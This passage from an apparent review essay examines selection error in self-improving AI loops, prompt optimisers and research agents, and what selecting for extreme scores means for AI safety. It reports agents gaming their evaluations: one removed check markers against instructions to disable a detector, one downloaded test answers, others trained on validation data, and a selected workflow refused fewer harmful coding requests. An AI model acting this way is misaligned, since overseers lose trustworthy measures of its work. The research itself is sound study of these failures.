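None of these experiments measures whether population-based training selects for agents whose scores vary from run to run, rather than just for high scores. Doulazmi and colleagues exploited variation between training runs. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues' method reduced the standard deviation across eight models from 3.4 to 0.6 points, but this measures how similar the models were to one another, not how consistent each one was. A direct test would run the final agents many times and compare their variation with that of separately trained agents with similar averages.

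The 2017 copying rule gives some reason to expect little bias towards high-variance agents. An agent in the top 20% gains one copy on average, and an agent in the bottom 20% disappears. If scores spread equally in both directions, a more variable agent with the same mean lands in both groups more often, so its gains and losses cancel out.

The gamblers from the first example would even decline. In a population of ten gamblers and ninety steady agents, each scored on one run, about three gamblers succeed and seven fail. The seven disappear and the three gain one copy each, which leaves six gamblers. If training changes nothing else, almost none remain after ten rounds, although the same gamblers would take over if selection used tournaments of seven.

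The final choice favours gamblers more, because it keeps only the top scorer. If training stopped after the first round, six gamblers would still have an 88% chance of supplying the winner. A rule that keeps old high scores may also favour variable agents, since it gives them many chances to set a lucky record and ignores their bad runs.

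## How much of the progress reported by self-improving AI systems is selection error?

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting the instructions or code that control them. In each round of the simplest loop, a language model proposes several changes, the system scores each new version on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaces the current version if its score is higher. The system uses the same score to choose which change to keep and to record progress.

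On a 16-question test, each question is worth 6.25 percentage points. If the current version answers 9 correctly and a new one answers 11, the log shows a gain of 12.5 points, which may be real or due to two lucky answers. The optimizer's curse applies to this score in every round.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Hu and Tang, measures how much of the gain from self-improvement is real. They let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received the current instruction and four examples where it had failed, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. To find the real gain, Hu and Tang tested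 instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used for selection.

The first rewrite often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace, depending on the task and model, and new versions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. In most rounds, the loop was therefore selecting from mostly harmful changes.

### Errors that the candidates share

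The system compares all four new versions with the same current version. If the current version happens to do badly on the test questions, all four look better than they are. Hu and Tang therefore write the measured gain of each candidate as

true gain + shared error + individual error.

The shared error adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cannot change which candidate ranks first, but it can change whether that candidate seems to beat the current version. Individual errors affect both the ranking and that comparison. In the experiments, individual errors made up 44 to 60% of the error variance, and the rest was shared.

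Suppose true gains are normally distributed with a mean of −7 points and a standard deviation of 7, close to the estimates for the larger model on TREC after the first round. With 16 fresh questions, both kinds of error might have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With 256 questions, that falls to 1.4.

| Fresh test questions | Rounds in which the best of four looks better | Average measured gain when accepted | Average real gain when accepted |
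|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 51% | 4.4 | 3.6 |

With 16 questions, almost all of the measured gain is error. If the candidates were all equally harmful, each accepted change would make the system worse, but its log would record only gains.

Hu and Tang tested the model on 72 changes that real loops accepted in their first round. With 16 questions, the measured gains exceeded the actual gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model had implied 9.0. With 64 questions, the average excess was 3.2 points, and the model had implied 3.8. The agreement holds only on average, since on Banking77 with 16 questions the excess was 12.9 points and the model had implied 7.0.

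### What happens when the loop reuses its questions

Most self-improving systems use the same selection set in every round. A version that won by luck therefore keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. If the current version has a true accuracy of 60% but a recorded score of 70%, a candidate with a true accuracy of 65% will usually lose, unless it is lucky on the same questions.

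Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It resembles the lucky elites in MAP-Elites, but it can also protect the system, because a harmful candidate has to beat the inflated score too. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes accepted after the first one were too high by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points the model gives for fresh questions.

The errors still accumulate. In loops with 16 questions, the current version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth. These figures allow for the luck of the starting instruction.

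Drawing new questions in every round removes the lock-in, but it gave worse results in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs with 64 questions per round, loops with new questions accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, compared with 16 changes, 25% of them harmful, for loops that reused their questions. The final real gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. Three runs are weak evidence, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

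### Reported and real gains in the pre-registered runs

For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. They used eight random seeds per setting and drew the proposer's failure examples from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for greedy loops, which accept any change with a positive measured gain. The "excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

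| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference to the real gain on the other two tasks.

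Combining these runs with those that used stricter acceptance rules or other Qwen models gives an estimate of how much reported progress is error. After 19 rounds, the 151 runs with 16 questions showed an average gain of 17.0 points, of which 6.2 were real, so about 64% of the gain was error. The 55 runs with 256 questions showed an average gain of 16.0 points, of which 14.2 were real, so about 11% was error. The logs looked almost the same in both cases. The comparison is rough because the stricter rules were used only with the smaller question sets.

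The share of error also depends on how much room is left for improvement. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a one-sentence instruction, its first rewrite provided roughly all of the gain. Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, selection scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0.

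### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

If most changes are harmful, a small positive score is not enough reason to accept one. In the simplest case, with no shared error, shrinkage implies that a candidate's expected true gain is positive only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true gain, s is the standard deviation of true gains and e is the standard deviation of the error. With μ = −7, s = 7 and e = 5.6, the threshold is 4.5 points.

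Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in whole runs:

- McNemar's test looks at the questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly, and accepts the new version if it wins more of them than chance would explain at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
- The pilot-calibrated rule applies shrinkage, using an earlier run to estimate how good new versions usually are.

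The table shows the real gains with 16 questions.

| Rule | TREC, 1.5 billion | TREC, 7 billion | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Pilot-calibrated | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance overall. McNemar's test was far too strict for a set of 16 questions, where the smallest lead that can pass is five wins and no losses, or 31 percentage points. It accepted three changes in 32 runs, while the greedy rule accepted 69. Nineteen of those 69 lowered held-out accuracy, so most of the changes that McNemar's test would have blocked were improvements.

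Averaged over the four settings, the pilot-calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the pilot-calibrated rule runs from −4.3 to +0.1, so any benefit over greedy is likely to be very small.

The same rule had done better on isolated decisions with fresh questions, where one greedy decision with 16 questions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while a pilot-calibrated decision raised it by 0.28. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs. If an inflated score already makes the greedy loop less likely to accept changes, a stricter rule mostly blocks real improvements.

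### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two well-known programs for improving prompts. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and write new instructions. It uses one validation set throughout and returns the candidate that scores best on it. The table shows GEPA's gains after 1,000 scored answers, averaged over five runs. Qwen3.5-4B performed the tasks, and a larger Qwen model wrote the instructions.

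| Task | Reported gain, 16 validation items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC with 16 items, half of the reported gain was error. The final program's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting program's was about 5.5 points too low. A reported gain includes the errors in both scores, but selection biases only the final one.

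Longer searches increased the reported gain but not the real one. In new runs with 2,250 scored answers and 16 validation items, the reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5.

However, the small validation set did not make GEPA's final program worse. Each candidate took fewer evaluations to score, so in the longer runs GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. The wider search seems to have made up for the noisier selection. A small set can therefore be a reasonable way to find a good program even when its scores measure progress poorly. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so this error does not affect them.

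MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, gained more from accurate scores because it could not use the computation saved by scoring on fewer validation items to propose more instructions. On TREC, its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 validation items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the validation scores showed a gain of 5.0 points, but the selected program was really 1.6 points worse than the original.

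These experiments all tested instructions for fairly small models on tasks with a definite right answer. They show how large the error can be, but the percentages may not apply to systems that rewrite code or act over many steps. Run-to-run variation in such systems would add more noise to each score.

### Checking the start and the finish on unused questions

One way to measure a loop's real gain is to set some questions aside and use them only to compare the starting version with the latest one. Hu and Tang call this an audit. An audit with 64 questions takes 128 extra evaluations, only a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses over 20 rounds. The next table covers the 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

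| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage required no extra resources and removed most of the average bias, but it left biases of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. It estimates how much the candidates' individual errors have inflated the winner's lead, so it misses errors that all candidates share.

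The 64-question audit had no bias on average, but its typical error of 5.7 points was almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2. It can show that a reported gain of 30 points is mostly false, but not whether a gain of 3 points is real. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred questions. The loop's own scores can also be more accurate than an audit. With 256 selection questions, their typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-question audit of the same runs.

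### Research agents on long runs

AI research agents run a similar loop on whole programs. They write code that trains a machine-learning model, score the result on validation data and build on the best attempts. A common test is MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its final submission would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

Earlier studies found that such agents got worse results on long runs, and attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted to quirks of the validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that the scores themselves were unreliable, and tested this explanation on 30 of the competitions.

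A 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues found that choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. No agent can do this in practice, because the test scores are hidden. The figure probably overstates what better validation could achieve. Medals are awarded on the same test score, so choosing the submission with the highest one partly favours submissions that were lucky on the test set.

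In the older set-up, each agent divides the data itself and reports its own validation score. Two programs may then be scored on different data, and one can rank higher because its portion was easier. With fixed data, the programs would share much of that error, so it would not affect their ranking.

Faulty scoring code can do even more damage. One agent had to predict which of two chatbots people preferred. Its program stored the correct answers as words but configured the scoring function for numbers, and the function returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were. No later program could beat that perfect score, so the search could make no further progress.

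Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced self-reporting with a procedure they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search, they divide the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. A separate system scores each program on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the correct answers.
3. When the search ends, the system chooses the final program by its score on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

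They measured success by percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent would have beaten.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These scores, from the paper's results table, imply gains of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but its text gives 13.0 and 18.4 without explaining the difference. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the small fall with self-reported scores between 24 and 72 hours could easily be chance, but the gap between the two methods is much too large to be.

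To check for overfitting, the researchers also chose final programs by their scores on the search data, which the agents had been trying to improve for the whole run. If the agents had adapted to quirks of those data, test results should have fallen over time. They kept rising, and choosing by scores on the untouched data was only marginally better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier decline. Their experiment supports this, but it changed the data splits, the scoring code and the agents' access to the answers all at once, so it can't separate the effect of lucky splits from that of faulty scoring.

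Hidden evaluation doesn't remove every kind of false progress. On another benchmark of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the recorded best result on 11, and a manual audit found problems with five of those. In the most serious case, the agent had downloaded the test answers from a public website and got a perfect score.

Newer agents also continue to improve on long runs. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its medal rate on all 75 MLE-bench competitions rose to 76.0% when the time limit increased to 48 hours. It used one run per time limit, so the results don't show how much the rate varies by chance. *ScienceFlow* (2026) ran its agent three times, and the agent won a medal at least once on 54 of the 75 tasks. This figure counts the best of three runs, so the paper calls it descriptive and reports the average medal rate per run as its main result.

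### Why research agents may overfit so little

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks and found almost no overfitting. They think this is because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to encode quirks of the validation data.

In one experiment, researchers condensed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new agent's model matched or beat the original, within a margin of 5%. In another experiment, the agent was told only whether each model beat the best so far, and it did as well as agents that saw exact scores.

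Limited feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. If the validation data can influence the final model only through a message with N possible values, at most N different models can result. For a fixed model tested on n examples, the chance that measured and true accuracy differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Adding up this chance over N models shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them is off by more than

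√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can occur in about 14 million combinations of positions among the remaining 49. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the limit on the error in the last one's score is 4.7 percentage points. With 16 examples, the limit would be 83 points, which is too loose to be of much use.

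The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. These are consistent with the much larger errors in Hu and Tang's loops, because the validation sets here were hundreds of times larger. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, an excess of 13 to 20 points with 16 questions corresponds to about 0.7 to 1.1 points with 5,000. Hu and Tang's instructions were also short, at most 180 words, so brevity alone does not prevent selection error.

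The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some then trained their models on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. New agents working from a short description couldn't reproduce any of these false gains, so testing for reproducibility caught all 38, but it also flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

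A broader comparison also found modest errors. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 tasks for 100 steps each, with the test data hidden. The agents' average test improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 on a common scale. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30% of the test improvement, depending on the agent. This difference includes both overstatements and understatements, so the average overstatement was probably smaller. But the scale records any result below the baseline as zero, which can hide harmful changes. A greedy loop that kept every change with a better validation score nearly matched the best of the more complex agents (0.192 compared with 0.193).

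### Finalists that fell and finalists that rose

The optimizer's curse predicts that winners will usually score lower when retested, but some changes in score have other causes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for bonus rewards that help an agent learn to solve puzzles in a simulated grid of rooms. The agent earns them for general events, such as picking up an object or opening a door.

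Two methods tested 120 candidates each. Random search chose candidates independently, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, concentrated new candidates around successful earlier ones. A candidate's score was the agent's average success rate during training, over two tasks with three random seeds each. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method with ten new seeds per task.

| Method | Candidate | Search score | Score with new seeds |
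|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two methods. Selection error can explain why the CMA-ES scores fell. It should have affected random search less, because the random-search candidates probably differed more in quality, but it can't explain why all three random-search scores rose.

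Metoyer notes that the new seeds may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Each group of ten candidates shared the same seeds during the search, so a favourable set would have raised all ten scores. Candidates 92 and 94 were in the same group, so their high search scores may partly reflect the same luck. Nobody has tested this explanation.

A third test, with 20 new seeds, compared candidates 113 and 57, each method's best performer in the second test. On the two original tasks, candidate 113 averaged 0.593, almost the same as before, while candidate 57 fell from 0.632 to 0.581, as one might expect of a candidate chosen for its high score. Neither was reliably better on those tasks. On a new task not used in the search, candidate 113 scored 0.457 and candidate 57 scored 0.298. The CMA-ES search had overstated how good its winner was, but the winner was still a good choice.

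## What does selecting for extremes mean for AI safety?

A developer who overrates the winner of a search usually ends up with a worse prompt or program than expected. The consequences are more serious if the winner also does harm that nobody scored. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Selection from a large pool depends on the upper tail of the scores.
2. A harm that the score leaves out does not count against a candidate.
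3. Candidates that take risks or exploit faults in the scoring can therefore win.

The first step holds for best-of-n, strict truncation and large tournaments. It is much weaker for tournaments of two, and a wide spread gives no advantage under pass-or-fail scoring. The other two steps need extra conditions.

### When does an unscored harm spread?

If a harm is unrelated to the score, selecting the highest-scoring candidate makes the harm neither more nor less common. Suppose 5% of a model's programs contain a security flaw that no test detects, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the other programs. Then 5% of the selected programs will have the flaw, however many candidates each is chosen from.

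Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is a fixed property of an output, such as containing a flaw,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and the trait,

where w is the factor by which a round of training or selection multiplies an output's probability. An unscored trait therefore becomes more common only if the outputs that have it tend to gain probability.

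For best-of-n, w is the factor nF^(n−1) described earlier, which is large only for top scores. Selection can therefore make a harmful trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the average score. Suppose flawed programs are rare, and their scores have the same mean as other programs' scores but twice the standard deviation. Best-of-100 then returns flawed programs about 11 times as often as the model writes them, the same factor as for the variable entrant in tournaments of 100.

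Selection spreads a harm only if the harm is more common among high-scoring outputs than among the rest. High variance alone does not imply that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a model that tries unusual proof strategies may get very uneven scores without harming anyone.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, with three random seeds for each rate. They then measured how often wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

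Suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time had almost no influence by the end of training. With four options, as in the paper's example question, 25% is no better than guessing. At 50%, one of the three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two of the three did. Models learned this habit because following suggestions often earned the reward. The task did not require it, since models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

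The Price equation can explain such changes but not predict them, because w has to be measured at every step. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters, and the habit appeared with some seeds but not others under identical settings.

### Candidates that exploit the scoring

Selection directly favours candidates that exploit a fault in the scoring program, because the fault raises their scores. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. One experiment was meant to stop agents from inventing the results of software tools they had never run. The scoring program checked the agents' logs for special markers and gave a maximum score of 2.

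After 150 rounds, the highest-scoring agent had 2.0 and the runner-up 1.67. The runner-up had partly solved the problem. The winner had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check no longer detected anything. Selecting the maximum score would have meant choosing the agent that disabled the check. The researchers discovered this, and they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents the system produced.

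Wahi describes a prompt search that raised an automatic judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. In a separate incident, incorrect labels caused correct compliance rules to be removed from a prompt.

A candidate can win by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program even if its scores don't vary much. One that exploits the flaw reliably wins more often than one that does so occasionally, and repeating the same test won't reveal the problem.

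### Losses that the score does record

One reply to the safety argument is that risky candidates also lose points when their risks go wrong. In the example of the steady agents and the gamblers, running each agent 20 times made a gambler unlikely to win. But the gamblers failed on most of their runs, whereas a dangerous agent might fail very rarely.

Suppose 90 careful agents score 1 on every run. Ten others take a shortcut that scores 2 on 99% of runs but causes a disaster on the other 1%, which scores −1,000. That score reflects the full harm of the disaster, so a shortcut agent's true average is about −8. The selector tests every agent equally often and keeps the one with the highest average in those tests.

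| Runs per agent | Chance that a shortcut agent wins |
|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 300 | 40% |
| 500 | 6% |

A shortcut agent that has no disasters in its test runs averages 2 and beats every careful agent. With 100 runs each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten shortcut agents has no disasters. The reply is therefore correct if the tests are long enough for disasters to appear. If disasters were ten times rarer and lowered the score ten times as much, the selector would need about ten times as many runs. More runs would not help if the score left disasters out.

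The scoring rule also determines how much a recorded loss counts. If the rule adds points for progress and subtracts points for danger, enough progress can outweigh a danger that the scoring program predicted correctly.

### A robot that chooses among 75 actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured harm directly, using a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm had to complete tasks without gripping objects wrongly or touching obstacles and human hands. The researchers tested 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, and ran each of the 60 cases ten times per setting.

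At every decision, the model generated up to 75 short sequences of movements. A scoring program simulated five steps of each, gave equal weight to safety and progress, and chose the one with the highest score. The robot carried out those five steps, and the process repeated.

The researchers put errors only into the scoring program. One version used incorrect object positions, with a typical error of 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows the results over all 60 cases.

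| Scoring | Candidates | Completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Three imperfect versions combined | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Selection with imperfect scoring was still better than no selection on both measures. It achieved about half the improvement in safe completion that perfect scoring did, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. Violations still occurred with perfect scoring, which was perfect only in that the simulation was accurate, partly because the scoring rule could allow progress to outweigh a violation.

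A larger pool made results worse in some groups of tasks. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with the arm simulated as too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The drop may be partly luck, because Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

They later reported 18 repetitions per case, in which safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. These seem to include the original ten. If so, safe completions in the new runs alone fell from 28 to 23 out of 40, a drop in the same direction that could easily be chance. The predicted score in this group also fell, so this isn't a simple case of the score rising while the true value falls.

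A frying-pan task was closer to that pattern. With wrong object positions, increasing the candidates from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted score of the chosen actions from 0.12 to 0.20, but their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it succeeded every time with perfect scoring. In a banana-placing task with the arm simulated as too weak, violations rose from four runs in ten with 5 candidates to eight in ten with 50, and the robot finished the task every time.

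### Why a safety filter missed the violations

An obvious remedy is to reject every action the scoring program predicts to be unsafe and choose the one with the most progress from the rest. Khattar and colleagues tested this on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the version with wrong object positions. Even with the filter, the chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75.

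The scoring program had predicted no violation for any of these actions, so no filter based on the same predictions could have identified them. A larger pool contains more actions that make fast progress but look safe only because the predictions are wrong. For example, the quickest route to a cup might pass close to someone's hand, and an error of a few centimetres could make the route look clear.

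Some of the 66 additional unsafe choices may come from difficult decisions that were counted only with 75 candidates. With 5 candidates, the researchers left out 268 decisions in which no action looked safe, while with 75 there were no such decisions. But unsafe choices that the program had judged safe also rose, from 17 to 50 with the arm simulated as too weak and from 16 to 42 with it simulated as too strong, and those counts left out no decisions.

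Unsafe choices were rare. The 40 cases produced 400 runs with at most 40 decisions each, so the 161 unsafe choices were roughly 1% of all decisions.

### How much can one round amplify a rare output?

Best-of-n can return only outputs that the model produces. If the model produces an output with probability p, that output appears np times on average in n draws, so the chance that best-of-n returns it is at most np. When n = 100, an output with a one-in-a-million chance per draw therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected.

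Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that a random output scores no higher than the output in question. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns that output with probability

F^n − (F − p)^n.

The first term is the chance that all n scores are at or below the output's score, and the second is the chance that they are all below it. The difference equals p times the sum of n terms, F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)(F − p) + … + (F − p)^(n−1). Each term is at most 1, so the difference is again at most np. The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as all those that would cause serious harm.

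Best-of-n makes an output close to n times as common only if its score is among the very highest. With n = 100, a rare output at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as common, while one at the median practically disappears. Best-of-n therefore makes a harmful output much rarer if it scores poorly.

The limit applies to each selection, so the total risk also depends on how many selections take place. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and its model produces a certain harmful answer once in a million draws. The answer appears about once a day without selection, but could appear up to 100 times a day with best-of-100. If a robot chooses among 75 candidates 40 times per run, an action with a one-in-a-million chance at each draw could occur in up to 0.3% of runs.

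Beirami and colleagues also prove that the earlier formula for the divergence K, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit, although Gao and colleagues, among others, treated it as exact. The formula is nearly exact if the model rarely produces the same output twice, but otherwise it can be far too high. For n = 100, it gives about 3.6, but if a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, K never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

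Rare harms can become much more common even when the divergence K is small. If an output's frequency rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, K increases by less than 0.0005. The upper bound np is more informative for these harms.

### When the winners become parents

The limit for a single round no longer holds when the winners produce the next set of candidates. Suppose a developer keeps the top 10% of a large population and refills it with copies of the survivors. If every member of a rare type survives, its share of the population grows tenfold each round. A type that starts as one in a million can reach 10% after five rounds and make up the whole population after six.

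A smaller advantage takes longer but can have the same result. If members of the type are twice as likely to survive as the others, they make up half of the population after about 20 rounds. If they are only 10% more likely to survive, it takes about 145 rounds.

Something similar happens when a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs and then repeats the process. If the imitation were perfect, the first round would change the distribution of scores from F to F^n and the second would change it to F^(n²). Three rounds of best-of-100 would then equal one round of best-of-1,000,000. In practice, a very rare output may never appear in the training data, in which case the training won't make it more common.

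Repeated selection makes a harmful trait more common as long as the trait stays correlated with high scores from one round to the next. If the trait instead lowers a candidate's chance of surviving each round, repeated selection removes it just as quickly.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about how to obtain reward instead of simply doing the task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at first and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. This result depends on the toy model's assumptions and doesn't show that such dominance is common in practice.

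Old scores can also preserve a harmful program that selection would otherwise remove. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check permissions, to make them cheaper to run. Some edited programs stored earlier decisions and checked again only when a user's access token changed. These programs passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that users could lose permission without their token changing, which made the programs unsafe.

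When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe one in 22 of 48 searches, although a correct alternative was available in each case. Rescoring on current tests removed all 22 failures. On a separate set of tests, rescoring reduced the number of unsafe programs from 25 to 3. The researchers designed the rule change to expose the problem, so 22 in 48 is not an estimate of how often it occurs elsewhere.

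### What does a clean test record show?

If an agent fails with probability r on each run, the chance of no failures in m independent runs is (1 − r)^m. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/m. So at the usual 95% confidence level, an agent with no failures in 100 runs could still fail up to about 3% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

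This calculation assumes that the developer chose the agent before testing it. If the developer tests 100 agents and picks one because its record is clean, there were 100 chances for a clean record to occur by luck. If all 100 agents failed at the rate in the last column below, there would still be a 5% chance that at least one had a clean record.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate, agent chosen in advance | Highest plausible failure rate, picked from 100 |
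|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.76% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.076% |

For long tests, the limit after picking from K agents is about (3 + ln K)/m, so picking from 100 agents makes it roughly two and a half times as high as for a single agent. A developer who already knows how failure rates vary across the pool can avoid this increase by combining that knowledge with each agent's own record to estimate its rate, as shrinkage does. Developers seldom have such knowledge about rare and severe failures.

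Choosing an agent by its score can be worse than choosing one by its clean record. In the shortcut example, taking the risk produces the top score, so the winner of a short test is almost certain to be one of the ten dangerous agents and to have a clean record.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce an unwanted behaviour for each of a set of test questions, then uses extreme-value theory to forecast how the risk grows with the number of questions in real use. This offers a way to learn about failures before they happen, but the forecasts depend on the test questions being similar to later ones, so they may miss a danger that appears only in unfamiliar situations.

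### Do selected agents misbehave more?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues give the clearest example of an agent becoming less safe after selection. They used an automatic search to improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to write code. After 20 rounds, they kept the workflow with the best score on ordinary programming exercises. They then asked the original and selected versions to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

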